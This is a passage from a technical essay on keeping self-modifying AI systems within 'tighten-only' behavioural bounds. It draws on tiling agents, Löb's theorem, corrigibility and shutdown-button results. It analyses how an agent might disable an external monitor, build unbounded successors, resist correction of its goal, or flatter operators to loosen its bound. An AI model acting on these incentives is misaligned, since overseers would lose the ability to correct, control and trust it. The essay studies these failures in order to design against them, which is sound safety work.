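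Asking a person works better when there is time to wait. ThriftyDAgger, another method in the survey, requests help when a situation is unfamiliar to a group of models or looks likely to end in failure, and it sets its thresholds to keep interventions within a limit. Help can arrive too late to prevent a dangerous contact, and a system that asks too readily leaves most of the work to people. Human help can also distort what the system learns. If a robot's grasp starts to slip and a person completes the lift, crediting the robot with the success reinforces the grasp that needed correcting.

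Forbidding the system from entering a situation prevents harm that neither a fallback nor a person could undo. One approach lets a robot explore only where it can return to its starting state with a chosen probability. This requires an accurate model of where its actions lead, and it can't prevent situations caused by something outside the system. For example, the shop can stop its program from opening a branch in Japan, but a customer may still write in about a price in yen.

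The choice therefore depends on who causes the situation and how long the system can wait. A ban makes sense for irreversible situations that the system would cause itself. For the others, asking a person is the better default, with a fallback until the person answers. All of these methods need some way to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar. Luo and colleagues report that neither operators' judgment nor learned triggers have been shown to detect every unsafe state.

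### Parameters, actions and effects

A limit on parameters seems to avoid the problem of listing situations, because designers can measure how far the parameters have moved without running the system. But equal changes in parameters can have very different effects on behaviour.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) examines a few parameters with an unusually large influence on a language model. Setting them to zero in OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion parameters, increased its perplexity by a factor of 3,663. Its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from about 61 to 27 per cent, close to random guessing. Training only the 4,096 parameters identified as most important reduced accuracy to 26 per cent, while training 4,096 randomly chosen parameters in the same layers raised it to 64 per cent. A limit on the number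 of changed parameters would treat these two training runs the same.

Large parameter changes can also leave behaviour unchanged. For example, a unit in a neural network might multiply its input by w, replace any negative result with zero, and multiply what remains by v. Changing w from 1 to 1,000 and v from 1 to 0.001 gives the same output for every input. A parameter limit would block this harmless change, but it might allow the removal of a few essential weights.

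Limits on parameters therefore need a proven conversion into limits on behaviour. The ball verifier has one for small controllers, but only for the scenarios its designers checked.

Changes in action probabilities predict side effects of training better than changes in parameters do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks and measured how much of their earlier ability they lost. KL divergence from the original model predicted the loss consistently, explaining 96 per cent of the variation in a small image classifier and 71 per cent in language models. The size of the weight changes and the number of weights changed did not. They measured the divergence only on the new task, so drift in one part of the domain can indicate problems in the rest, but it is not a reliable substitute for checking the rest. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation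 of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

The size of a change in action probabilities can also be a poor guide to the size of its effects. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulator, slightly smaller insulin doses can add up to a dangerous glucose level. If a program starts writing "certainly" where ρ always wrote "yes", the total variation distance at that word is 1, the maximum, even though the customer gets the same refund.

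Limiting effects directly has its own problem, because a good change may move the world as far from the reference as a bad one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested, in each of four grid worlds, whether any strength of occupancy penalty would rank the best policy above both a frozen safe policy and one that exploited a flawed reward. In two of the worlds, no strength worked in any of ten runs. This test is harder than the one set by Laidlaw and colleagues, who needed only to improve on the reference. Still, it shows that distance from ρ may not separate improvements from exploits even when designers measure the right thing.

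Of the three, action probabilities are the most practical place to apply a tighten-only bound, because software can check them before the system acts. An effect ceiling can then block specific outcomes that small changes in action might together produce.

### Memory, tools and the update procedure

A system can change its behaviour without changing its parameters. Suppose the refund program saves a note that customers in one postcode often commit fraud, then closes their accounts more often. If the designers test it with an empty memory, they will find no deviation.

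They can treat memory as part of the situation, in which case D has to include every possible set of notes. Or they can treat it as part of the policy, so that each new note is a self-modification and needs its own check. Either way, ρ must not read the notes the program wrote. If both policies read the note about the postcode, both may close more accounts, and the distance between them may stay near zero.

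The bound's domain has to cover the effects of each tool as well as the decision to use it. If someone alters the refund tool to pay twice the amount, the program may still call it exactly as often as ρ does, so a limit on action probabilities can't detect the change.

The update procedure doesn't need to resemble any reference, as long as something outside it checks every policy it produces. But the procedure must not be able to change that check, ρ, D or ε. Luo and colleagues describe two systems with this separation. ENPIRE lets coding agents rewrite a robot's training software but not the services that handle safety, resets and verification. RegenHarness does not allow its updater to weaken the rule for accepting updates. Luo and colleagues argue that the same protection should extend to any component that revises the learning procedure.

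### When an update outdates a safety guard

A guard can stop working after an update even if the guard itself hasn't changed. Luo and colleagues point out that a guard tested with a particular controller, command scale and reset routine is valid only for that combination.

Suppose a robot arm takes speed commands from 0 to 1, where 1 means 20 centimetres per second, and a guard blocks any command above 0.5, which limits the arm to 10 centimetres per second. If an update changes the scale so that 1 means 40 centimetres per second, the same guard allows 20. The policy may still output the same numbers, in which case checking its action probabilities against a limit would reveal no deviation.

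The survey lists similar dangers for other parts of a robot:

| What the update changes | Assumption it can break | Risk that remains after new checks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Commands and timing stay within the controller's limits | Contact that the sensors miss |
| World model or training data | Predicted contacts and failure rates match reality | Rare damage that limited tests miss |
| Reward or judge | A high score means safe, intended behaviour | Sensing errors that the judge shares |
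| Memory, skills or reset routine | The robot finishes in a state it can recover from | Damage that restoring old software can't undo |
| Training code | Tests stay isolated and access limits hold | Permitted experiments with unforeseen hazards |

These failures can reinforce one another. In SEAR, a simulated system that explores by itself, one run saved a success checker that went on to pass 699 attempts, 91 per cent of which had actually failed. That run's final success rate was 4.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 per cent in related runs without the checker.

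Luo and colleagues recommend recording which component versions each safety check covered, and treating the check as out of date when any of those components changes. For a deviation bound, D therefore has to specify the hardware, command scale and tools as well as what the system observes. They infer these requirements from past failures, and nobody has yet tested them over several generations of a self-revising robot.

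### Systems that the agent builds

The bound also has to cover any successor the program writes. If the refund program writes a second program and sends it all the difficult requests, the first program's policy can stay within ε of ρ even though the shop now treats customers very differently.

One solution is inheritance, where every successor gets the same ρ, a domain at least as large as its builder's, and a bound no higher than its builder's current one. By the same induction as before, every descendant stays within ε₀ of ρ. Delegation rules for permissions use the same principle.

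Inheritance doesn't limit how many successors a program can build. If each of 1,000 successors may raise the probability of a harmful event by 0.01 per episode, together they may cause ten extra events on average if each runs one episode. Designers can prevent this by making the program divide its allowance among its successors, so that their bounds add up to no more than its own. A program with an allowance of 0.01 could then build 1,000 successors with 0.00001 each, which would leave them almost no freedom to differ from ρ.

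A successor may also do a job that ρ never did. For example, a reference for refund requests doesn't cover how a program should set prices. Someone has to either supply a new reference before a pricing program runs or forbid the refund program from building one.

### The domain may grow but not shrink

Let Π(D, ε) be the set of policies that stay within ε of ρ in every situation in D. Adding a situation to D adds a condition, so it can remove policies from this set but never add any. At a fixed ε, enlarging D therefore tightens the constraint and shrinking D loosens it.

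Suppose the shop lowers ε from 0.10 to 0.05 but drops empty-parcel claims from D. The bound has tightened on paper, yet the program may now pay every such claim, where before it could pay at most one in ten. To rule this out, a tighten-only constraint needs two conditions:

εₜ₊₁ ≤ εₜ and Dₜ ⊆ Dₜ₊₁.

Any policy that satisfies the later constraint then also satisfies the earlier one, because it meets a stricter limit in every situation the earlier one covered.

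Designers can combine the two conditions by giving each situation its own bound, εₜ(s), and allowing none of these bounds to rise. For total variation, a situation outside D has a bound of 1, which every policy meets. Dropping empty-parcel claims from D would raise their bound from 0.10 to 1, so the rule forbids it. Adding a situation to D lowers its bound, which may force the system to undo earlier changes, as lowering ε can.

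The argument fails if the bound is on average distance. Suppose D contains 100 equally common situations, and the program copies ρ in 99 of them and departs from it completely in the other, so its average distance from ρ is 0.01. Adding 9,900 equally common situations in which it copies ρ reduces the average to 0.0001. Enlarging the domain has made the limit easier to meet, so an average bound can loosen unless the weight of each situation also stays fixed.

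Changing how situations are described can loosen even a worst-case bound. Suppose half of all refund requests come from new customers, and ρ pays nine per cent of requests from new and long-standing customers alike. The program then starts paying 18 per cent of those from long-standing customers and none from new ones. If D treats the two groups separately, the distance is 0.09 for each. If D merges them into one situation, the distance is zero, because the program still pays nine per cent overall. A tighten-only rule therefore has to stop the system from merging situations, though it may let the system divide them more finely.

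The designers need a default for new kinds of situation. If they define D as a list of known situations, the first request in yen falls outside it and the program can do anything with that request. If they define D as everything except a list of exemptions, the request falls inside it, and the program has to ask for help until someone supplies a reference. Supplying one permits actions that the constraint previously ruled out, so the operators have to make that decision.

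## Whether the system would keep the constraint

If a system can rewrite its own bound, or build a successor without one, the bound holds only as long as the system keeps it. Whether the system has reason to keep it depends on how it values its own future and on whether the bound is part of its goal or an obstacle to that goal.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues prove results about three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves at any step:

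- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goal it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal, but predicts its own actions as though its present policy would never change.
- A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but predicts that a rewritten version will follow the rewritten policy.

In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its goal with one that gives every outcome the top score. The hedonistic agent has an incentive to send the command. The realistic agent doesn't send it, because a version of itself that was satisfied with any result would win fewer games.

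For example, suppose the refund program earns a reward of 1 for each request it handles correctly, gets 80 per cent right, and has a discount factor γ of 0.9. After switching to a goal that any outcome satisfies, it would get only 50 per cent right.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 5.3 |

The ignorant agent's indifference to rewriting itself is also dangerous, because the agent may damage itself by accident.

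For the realistic agent, the theorem assumes that the first policy is optimal and that neither the agent's beliefs nor its goal depend on which modifications it has made. Every policy it later adopts then does as well, by the original goal, as the first policy would have done. The proof is by induction. An agent with an optimal policy never switches to one that would act worse in a situation that could arise, because keeping its current policy would score higher. The new policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to the next switch. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

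The guarantee covers only situations the agent's actual choices can lead to. It also assumes the agent knows what each modification will do.

### A bound inside the goal

Suppose the program receives a reward of 1 for each refund, and a total variation bound of 0.10 limits its refund probability to 0.19. Its return is then 1.9. Without the bound, it would refund every request.

If the designers write the bound into the goal, so that every request after a breach scores 0, dropping the bound is worth 0.19 for the present request and nothing afterwards. A realistic agent therefore keeps the bound. The designers don't need to penalize self-modification itself, because the agent can foresee the breaches that dropping the bound would lead to.

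The goal must also penalize breaches by successors. If it penalizes only the program's own breaches, the program can build an unbounded successor for an expected 9.19 in refunds.

A limit on probabilities is awkward to write as a goal, because in Everitt and colleagues' model the goal depends on actions and their results but not on the probabilities behind them. The shop would have to define a breach by counting refunds. Even a program that paid each request with probability 0.19, exactly at its limit, would pay more than 19 requests in 100 about 44 per cent of the time.

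A built-in prohibition can also remain in place but never apply. *Existential Indifference* (2026) considers a system whose design forbids it to use its own survival as a reason in planning. The system could plan for "task continuity" instead without triggering the prohibition. Similarly, the refund program could start issuing goodwill credits, which don't count as refunds under its goal.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of the realistic agent's stability, which is that the agent resists correction. If the designers specified the goal wrongly, the agent has reason to stop them from changing it. This is a particular problem for a bound that is supposed to tighten. Lowering the refund program's bound from 0.10 to 0.05 cuts its return from 1.9 to 1.4, so a program whose goal includes the original figure has reason to oppose the change. The designers could make the goal refer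 to whatever bound the operators currently set, but the program would then gain 0.5 by persuading the operators not to lower it.

### A bound outside the goal

If separate software enforces the bound and the goal counts only refunds, leaving the software alone is worth 1.9 and disabling it is worth 9.19. Even if a failed attempt would shut the program down permanently, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 19 per cent. If failure has no penalty, any chance of success makes trying worthwhile. The realistic agent's stable goal makes the problem worse, because every later version has the same reason to try.

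Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the enforcing software. They note that the chess agent could still alter the program that reports the state of the game, since that program is part of the environment. An external monitor is also part of the environment, so even an ignorant agent, which overlooks only changes to itself, may have reason to disable the monitor.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the point to people. If human enforcement keeps an agent from its goal, the agent has an instrumental reason to change the enforcement. Some designs remove the incentive to tamper with a reward process, for instance by scoring plans with the present reward function. They don't remove the refund program's incentive to change enforcement, because its reward process is working as intended and the limit keeps the reward low.

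How far the monitor is outside the agent is also a matter of degree. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a real agent is not cleanly separated from its environment and has to reason about itself as one more physical system. The monitor is part of the same physical world, and the agent may find ways to affect it that the designers did not foresee.

### Tiling agents

The realistic agent knows exactly how its successor will behave. A system that builds a more capable successor can't, because predicting all the successor's choices would require the same capability. It has to trust the successor on more general grounds.

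Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem using "tiling" agents, each of which approves a successor much like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, each agent acts only on proof, and Löb's theorem (1955) prevents it from approving a successor that relies on the same proof system.

Suppose the parent A uses a proof system T and takes an action only if T proves it safe, meaning that the system stays within its bound. A is deciding whether to build B, which would use the same proof system and the same rule.

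1. A may build B only if T proves that everything B does will be safe.
2. A knows that B will take an action only if T proves that action safe.
3. A therefore needs T to prove that if T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", T must already prove φ itself.
5. So T can support the inference only for actions that it already proves safe. A would have to check each of B's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

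Even if T is reliable and B is safe, A can't prove by this route that B is safe. The designers can't fix this by adding the missing inference to T for every statement, because that would include the statement 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem the enlarged system would then prove that 0 = 1.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

The proof starts with a statement φ for which T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". It then uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Such sentences exist for the same reason that a program can refer to its own code.

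- Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". T can also verify its own proof of ψ, so it proves "T proves ψ". Together these give φ, so T proves φ.
- T can carry out the reasoning in the last step itself. It therefore proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
- By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Joining the two gives "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ.
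- By the first step, T proves φ.

### What the repairs cost

The simplest repair gives the parent a stronger proof system than its successor. A system can prove that a weaker one is reliable without contradiction, so a parent at level 10 can trust a successor at level 9. But each generation reasons with a weaker system than the last, and a line that starts at level 10 must end after ten successors.

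Other constructions avoid this loss of strength but allow procrastination. An agent whose task is to press a button some day can leave it to its successor, which can leave it to the next, and so on, so that no version ever presses it. A deviation bound is less vulnerable to this problem than a task, because a particular version would have to commit the first breach at a particular step.

Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include sentences like ψ. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem, though adopting either means giving up some standard assumption about knowledge or belief.

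Agents that reason with probabilities escape the obstacle more directly because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for them, as Stuart Armstrong observed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch new tiling theorems. One version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. The paper's agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have committed to before learning its present circumstances.

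Demski and colleagues' most realistic theorem shows that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It assumes, among other things, that each modification changes only one of the agent's responses and can't force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its own future choice as accurately as if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call the assumption rather strong. The theorem also doesn't rule out self-modification when the agent sees no difference between modifying itself and staying the same.

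They add that a desirable property is unlikely to persist on its own. Every property the argument relies on must also persist, so a bound would survive only as part of a whole design that preserves itself.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That would allow a chain of successors, but someone would have to renew the trust when each period ends.

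Some deviation bounds avoid Löb's theorem because the parent can rely on a calculation instead of the successor's proofs. Suppose every successor must pass its action probabilities through code that blends them towards ρ when necessary, as described earlier. The parent can prove that this code returns probabilities within ε for any input. It can also require that every successor's successor contain the same code. The parent never has to assume that whatever T proves is true.

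This works for limits on action probabilities, but not for limits on where the system ends up or on the harm it causes. If a successor relies on proofs about the world to respect such a limit, the obstacle returns.

### Is stable self-improvement a separate problem?

In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that stable self-improvement needs its own solution. He argues that if an agent shares our values and estimates things as well as we do, the value of building a particular successor is one more quantity for it to estimate. The agent won't predictably overestimate or underestimate that value, so it will judge the successor correctly without a special rule for trusting it.

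People don't prove that their own reasoning is reliable either. They trust it as far as experience supports. They treat their past judgments as evidence, as they would a well-informed colleague's, and new considerations can overturn those judgments.

Christiano also argues that each change needs less certainty than researchers who favour formal proof often assume. They often imagine a system that makes a billion modifications. Keeping the total risk to one per cent would then require each change to have a failure probability of at most one in 100 billion, which ordinary testing can't establish. Christiano argues that only "tens" of changes matter, because ten changes that each raise efficiency by 30 per cent multiply it almost fourteenfold, and by then the system would be so much better at designing AI that the earlier work would be obsolete. If each change carries a one per cent risk, all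 ten succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Designers can keep the number of changes low by batching small improvements, which Christiano estimates would reduce speed by less than a quarter.

Earlier versions can also watch their successors at work. Christiano worries most about errors that would lead the system to conceal them. These require a rare kind of bug that leaves the program behaving almost exactly as intended while it pursues something else.

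The argument is convincing against the demand for proof at every step. It also suits a bound with a fixed reference, because the earlier version then has something definite to measure. But it assumes the agent already shares our values, and a constraint is mainly useful when designers can't assume that. Christiano compares self-improvement with ordinary software, where nobody is searching for the rare input that breaks the program, and doubts that an AI's pursuit of its goals poses the threat that such a search would. The teacher that used its KL allowance to learn to stay silent suggests otherwise, because training found a gap in the limit without any outside attacker.

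### Small mistakes that grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops this assumption but keeps the others, including that beliefs and goals don't depend on past modifications. The agent in the paper can rewrite itself in any way at any time and receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and nobody corrects it.

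Let η be the most value that an imperfect agent's initial policy can give up compared with the best available, measured from the start. By step t, the expected shortfall in its remaining value can be as large as

min( η/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ).

The permitted shortfall grows over time because of discounting. A loss of x at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹x at the start, so an agent that may waste η today can plan to waste η/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t, up to the largest possible return. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the permitted shortfall is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.21 at step 30, and the whole return of 10 by step 67. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor γ of this limit.

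Other imperfections don't grow in this way. The table shows their worst-case limits for γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01:

| Imperfection | Largest loss, out of 10 | Does self-modification make it grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly suboptimal choices | 0.01 at step 1, 10 by step 67 | Yes |
| A goal wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.20 | No |
| Beliefs wrong by up to 0.01 in total variation | 1.65 | No |
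| Too steep a discount rate | Depends on the two rates | No |

An agent with slightly wrong beliefs or goals still chooses its successors perfectly by its own standards, so each version inherits the error without enlarging it. This supports part of Christiano's case, since imperfect knowledge alone doesn't make each successor worse than the last. But an agent that chooses imperfectly may pick a successor that chooses even worse.

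These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate. The loss never exceeds η for someone who discounts the future exactly as the agent does. The deterioration matters if people care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to make planning manageable.

The result weakens the case for putting a bound inside the goal. The refund program that scores nothing after a breach has an expected return of 1.9 while it complies. A plan to respect the bound for 50 requests and then abandon it would lower its expected return at the start by less than 0.01, because 1.9 × 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.0098. A program that is within 0.01 of optimal could adopt that plan.

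Enforcing the constraint at every step would stop the decline. By the earlier formula for returns, when γ is 0.9, a policy within 0.01 of ρ in every situation has a return at most 1 below ρ's. This limit is the same at step 67 as at step 1.

### How one loosening leads to another

Suppose the refund program is allowed to raise its own bound, and each version rates a five per cent rise as harmless. Five such rises take the bound from 0.10 to about 0.128. But the size of rise that the program rates as harmless may itself depend on the bound. If that size doubles after every rise, the increases are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent, and the bound reaches about 0.35.

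The original version might never have approved 0.35, but it approved 0.105 without foreseeing that the next version would judge by a looser standard. A realistic agent with perfect foresight would have refused the first increase, so reaching 0.35 this way requires a mistake in prediction or choice. Such mistakes can be hard to notice because the harm may appear only many versions later or in an unusual situation.

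A tighten-only rule prevents this gradual loosening from starting. No version of the system may raise the bound at all, so none has to judge how large an increase is safe.

But the rule must also stay in place. If an attempt to edit it counts as an action, and the reference policy ρ never takes that action, a total variation bound of 0.10 would still let the program attempt an edit with probability 0.10 at each request. At that rate, it would more likely than not have tried by the seventh request. A likelihood-ratio cap, or a limit on the KL divergence of the new policy from ρ, would rule out such attempts. Designers who prefer total variation need a separate ban on editing the rule.

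The system can also become less disposed to obey the rule without any change in behaviour that the bound could detect. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* therefore regards monitoring and training on rewards as incomplete as long as a system controls what it can represent, how it learns and which edits it accepts. A tighten-only rule stops the system from loosening ε step by step, but if the rule is only an instruction in the system's own memory, the system's commitment to ε can still weaken gradually.

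### A constraint the system endorses or one it cannot reach

An endorsed constraint can work without a monitor. A system that treats a breach as a loss has reason to avoid breaches its designers never imagined, including those by a successor running on someone else's computer. A more capable realistic agent is also better at foreseeing which rewrites would lead to a breach.

Designers would have to install that goal accurately and keep it intact through every revision. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will refuse certain uses, considers a chain in which each system helps build its successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee. It expects this to be extremely difficult, since developers can't yet reliably steer the behaviour of even one generation. Success would also be dangerous, because the chain works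 by suppressing people's ability to change the systems' goals, and they may need that ability to correct a mistake.

A constraint that the system can't access, such as an effect ceiling with an intact monitor, doesn't depend on the system's goals. Engineers can inspect, test and repair the monitor, and operators can tighten the bound without the system's agreement.

A better optimizer has more to gain from removing the limit and is more likely to find a way to do it. Tětek and colleagues list indirect ways a system might modify itself, including manipulating the human operator, exploiting bugs and influencing the development of a future AI. Software that checks each action may miss all of these.

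Using both kinds of constraint helps because a system that endorses its bound has less reason to test the monitor, and the monitor can catch a version that has stopped endorsing the bound. If one version in 100 stopped endorsing the bound, each of those versions tried once to get past the monitor, and one attempt in 100 succeeded, then one version in 10,000 would breach the bound. This calculation assumes the two failures are independent, but a revision that makes the system better at finding loopholes could weaken both protections.

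For present systems, the guarantee should rest on the external limit, because people can check that limit and nobody can yet verify what a system endorses. Both the limit and the system's endorsement of it need checking after each change to how the system improves itself. Pu and colleagues point out that a revised improvement process may relax its acceptance criteria or explore changes that the old one excluded, so guarantees for the old process don't automatically apply to the new one.

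For a system much more capable than its overseers, the external limit would depend increasingly on the system's willingness to leave it alone. Such a system would be safer if it endorsed the operators' authority over the bound rather than any particular value of ε, because it would then have no reason to resist a correction. Demski and colleagues describe this as an AI trusting humans the way an agent trusts its successor, meaning that it would not prefer to interfere with their decisions. They present this as a goal for future tiling theorems, which they say are still far from offering significant practical advice.

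## Whether useful change survives a bound that only tightens

Even a system that willingly stays within its bound has fewer options each time the bound tightens. Some of the options it loses may be useful, and under a strict tighten-only rule it never gets them back.

### The best return available

Let J*(ε) be the highest return that any policy within ε of the reference policy ρ can achieve in a fixed environment. Any policy permitted under a smaller bound ε′ is also permitted under ε, so J*(ε′) ≤ J*(ε). This holds regardless of what the return measures or how capable the system is. At ε = 0, the policy must match ρ in every situation in the domain, so J*(0) is the return of ρ itself.

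For the refund program that earns 1 per refund, with γ = 0.9, J*(ε) is 10 × (0.09 + ε), so cutting the bound by one percentage point lowers J*(ε) by 0.1.

The last steps of tightening often remove the most value, because a system with a small allowance uses it on the most valuable changes first. Suppose the shop also deducts 10 for each account closure. The best policy closes no accounts under a bound of either 0.10 or 0.05, earning 0.19 per request under the first and 0.14 under the second. At zero, the program has to go back to closing one account in every hundred requests, and it earns −0.01. The second cut of 0.05 therefore lowers earnings by 0.15 per request, three times as much as the first.

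### Rising scores under a falling limit

The theorem limits the best return available, which may be far above what the system currently earns. Suppose the refund program, again with no deduction for closures, starts at ρ and gradually finds better policies while the bound drops by 0.02 each month:

| Month | Bound | Program's refund probability | Program's return | Best return available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
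| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

After three months, the shop might conclude that tightening has no downside. Designers could find out how much room for useful change is left by running the same search in a simulator under a looser bound and comparing the results.

When the score leaves out something important, tightening the bound can also improve the real outcome. If the program gains points by closing accounts, cutting the bound from 0.10 to 0.05 reduces the highest expected cost of wrongful closures from 11 to 6 per request. The best policy by the shop's standards is no better than before, but the program would not have chosen that policy.

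Improvement can continue even at ε = 0 if the reference policy learns. Suppose ρ follows the shop's current rulebook. The rulebook is then part of the situation, so a program that copies ρ exactly will change its behaviour when the managers rewrite the rules. The program must not be able to edit the rulebook, or the bound would restrict nothing.

### When a tighter bound is more dangerous

Suppose a warehouse robot starts to slide on a wet ramp. Braking makes the slide worse, and the robot has three seconds to steer out of it, with one choice per second. Engineers tuned its reference policy on dry floors, so ρ steers with probability 0.05 and otherwise brakes. Under a bound of 0.60, a robot that has learned about wet floors can steer with probability 0.65 each second, and it fails to recover from about 4 per cent of slides. If the designers tighten the bound to 0.10, the probability of steering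 drops to 0.15 and the robot fails to recover from about 61 per cent of slides, a difference that tests on dry floors might never reveal.

Tightening can also stop a system from asking for help. Under a bound of 0.05, the refund program can't always refer customers to staff, so it has to decide some requests itself, even when nobody anticipated them. Designers can avoid this by exempting requests for help from the measure of deviation.

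The reference may also be unsafe. Suppose a regulator allows wrongful closures in at most 0.2 per cent of requests, while ρ makes them in 1 per cent. A policy must differ from ρ by at least 0.008 to comply, so tightening ε below that figure, to 0.005 for example, forces the program to break the regulator's rule.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for this problem. In each round, the algorithm improves the policy's reward, then moves the policy back towards the reference and onto the set of policies that meet a separate cost limit. The allowed distance from the reference starts small and grows whenever costs rise or reward falls. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase in this distance guarantees that some policy satisfies both limits.

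On five control tasks, including traffic management and driving, the algorithm got 40 per cent more reward on average than competing methods, with a tenth as many violations. Keeping the allowed distance fixed led to violations or lower reward. This is good evidence against tightening around a faulty reference. But the algorithm can loosen the bound safely only because somebody has specified the cost and the system can measure it. A bound on behaviour is mainly for harms that nobody has specified.

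### Mistakes that accumulate in one direction

Suppose the right bound is 0.10, and the designers make an independent estimate of it every month, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.02. If they always keep the lowest estimate so far, the bound will average about 0.067 after 12 months and 0.050 after 100. The estimates are correct on average, but a tighten-only rule keeps low errors and discards high ones. Designers can reduce this effect by pooling all their estimates and lowering the bound only when the pooled figure is clearly below the current bound.

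A single mistake also does much more harm if nobody can undo it. Cutting the refund program's bound from 0.10 to 0.05 makes it lose up to 0.05 per request. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted loss is up to 5 if the cut is permanent, but only up to about 0.48 if somebody reverses it after ten requests.

This gives designers a reason to hesitate before tightening, which is dangerous when the alarm is real. They can avoid this problem by adding a temporary limit below the permanent bound. Staff can lower the temporary limit at once and restore it later, much as active authority can move below a fixed effect ceiling. They lower the permanent bound only after a careful review.

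### Letting someone else loosen the bound

A temporary limit can't help the robot on the ramp or a program with a faulty reference, because both need more freedom than the permanent bound allows. The usual solution is to let an outside authority loosen the bound, but the nesting proof must then restart from the new value.

A stricter rule would bind the operators too, protecting against those who are careless, deceived or under commercial pressure. Hudson (2025) warns in *Corrigibility Transformation* that people could serve private interests through a channel for updating an AI's goals, so designers need to decide who may use it and for what. The same warning applies to a channel for loosening a bound.

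The system may also try to influence the authority. A bound of 0.10 is worth 0.5 more to the refund program than a bound of 0.05, so raising the probability of approval by p is worth 0.5p to it. If flattering reports would raise that probability from 10 to 40 per cent, they are worth 0.15, and the program would sacrifice up to that much return to produce them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) identifies the same risk in agents that learn from people's amendments, because these agents have an incentive to manipulate people into removing barriers to a higher score.

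Without changing the program's goal, operators can base their decisions on records the program doesn't control and allow only people to propose loosening the bound. If the program could submit unlimited proposals, the chance of at least one mistaken approval would grow with each one, as it does in an acceptance gate.

### Removing the incentive to interfere

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that designers should avoid building a system that looks for ways to manipulate them, even if they expect the search to fail. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the failure, and builds only successors that are also corrigible.

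They study an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It receives its normal score if they don't press it and a separate reward for shutting down if they do. They prove that if the shutdown reward is too low, the agent will accept a lower normal score to make a press less likely. If the reward is too high, the agent will accept a lower score to make a press more likely, perhaps by doing something harmful so that the programmers intervene.

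One proposed remedy is utility indifference, which compensates the agent so that it expects the same total either way. For the refund program, this would mean paying it 0.5 whenever the operators keep the bound at 0.05, so that both decisions are worth 1.9. Soares and colleagues show that an indifferent agent won't give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press. But the method has two serious faults:

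- **It doesn't protect successors.** The agent won't accept even a tiny cost to make new software obey the button. If it writes control software for heavy machinery, for example, it will leave out the shutdown function whenever that saves any effort.
- **It rewards managing the news.** Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the button after tails, an unpressed button always means heads. Its compensation for a press then rises to 10, so it builds the device.

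A refund program with this kind of compensation might likewise arrange for the operators to tighten its bound after every bad week. *Human Control* (2023) explains that an indifferent agent pursues its normal goal as if a shutdown instruction could never arrive. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that an agent with a cruder version of indifference may still avoid the shutdown button or dismantle it for parts.

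*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) relies instead on the agent's uncertainty about what a person wants, which makes an attempt to switch it off useful information. A refund program designed this way would treat a refusal to loosen its bound as evidence that extra refunds would harm the shop. Hudson objects that the approach works only if the agent is already trying to serve the person's interests, which designers don't know how to ensure.

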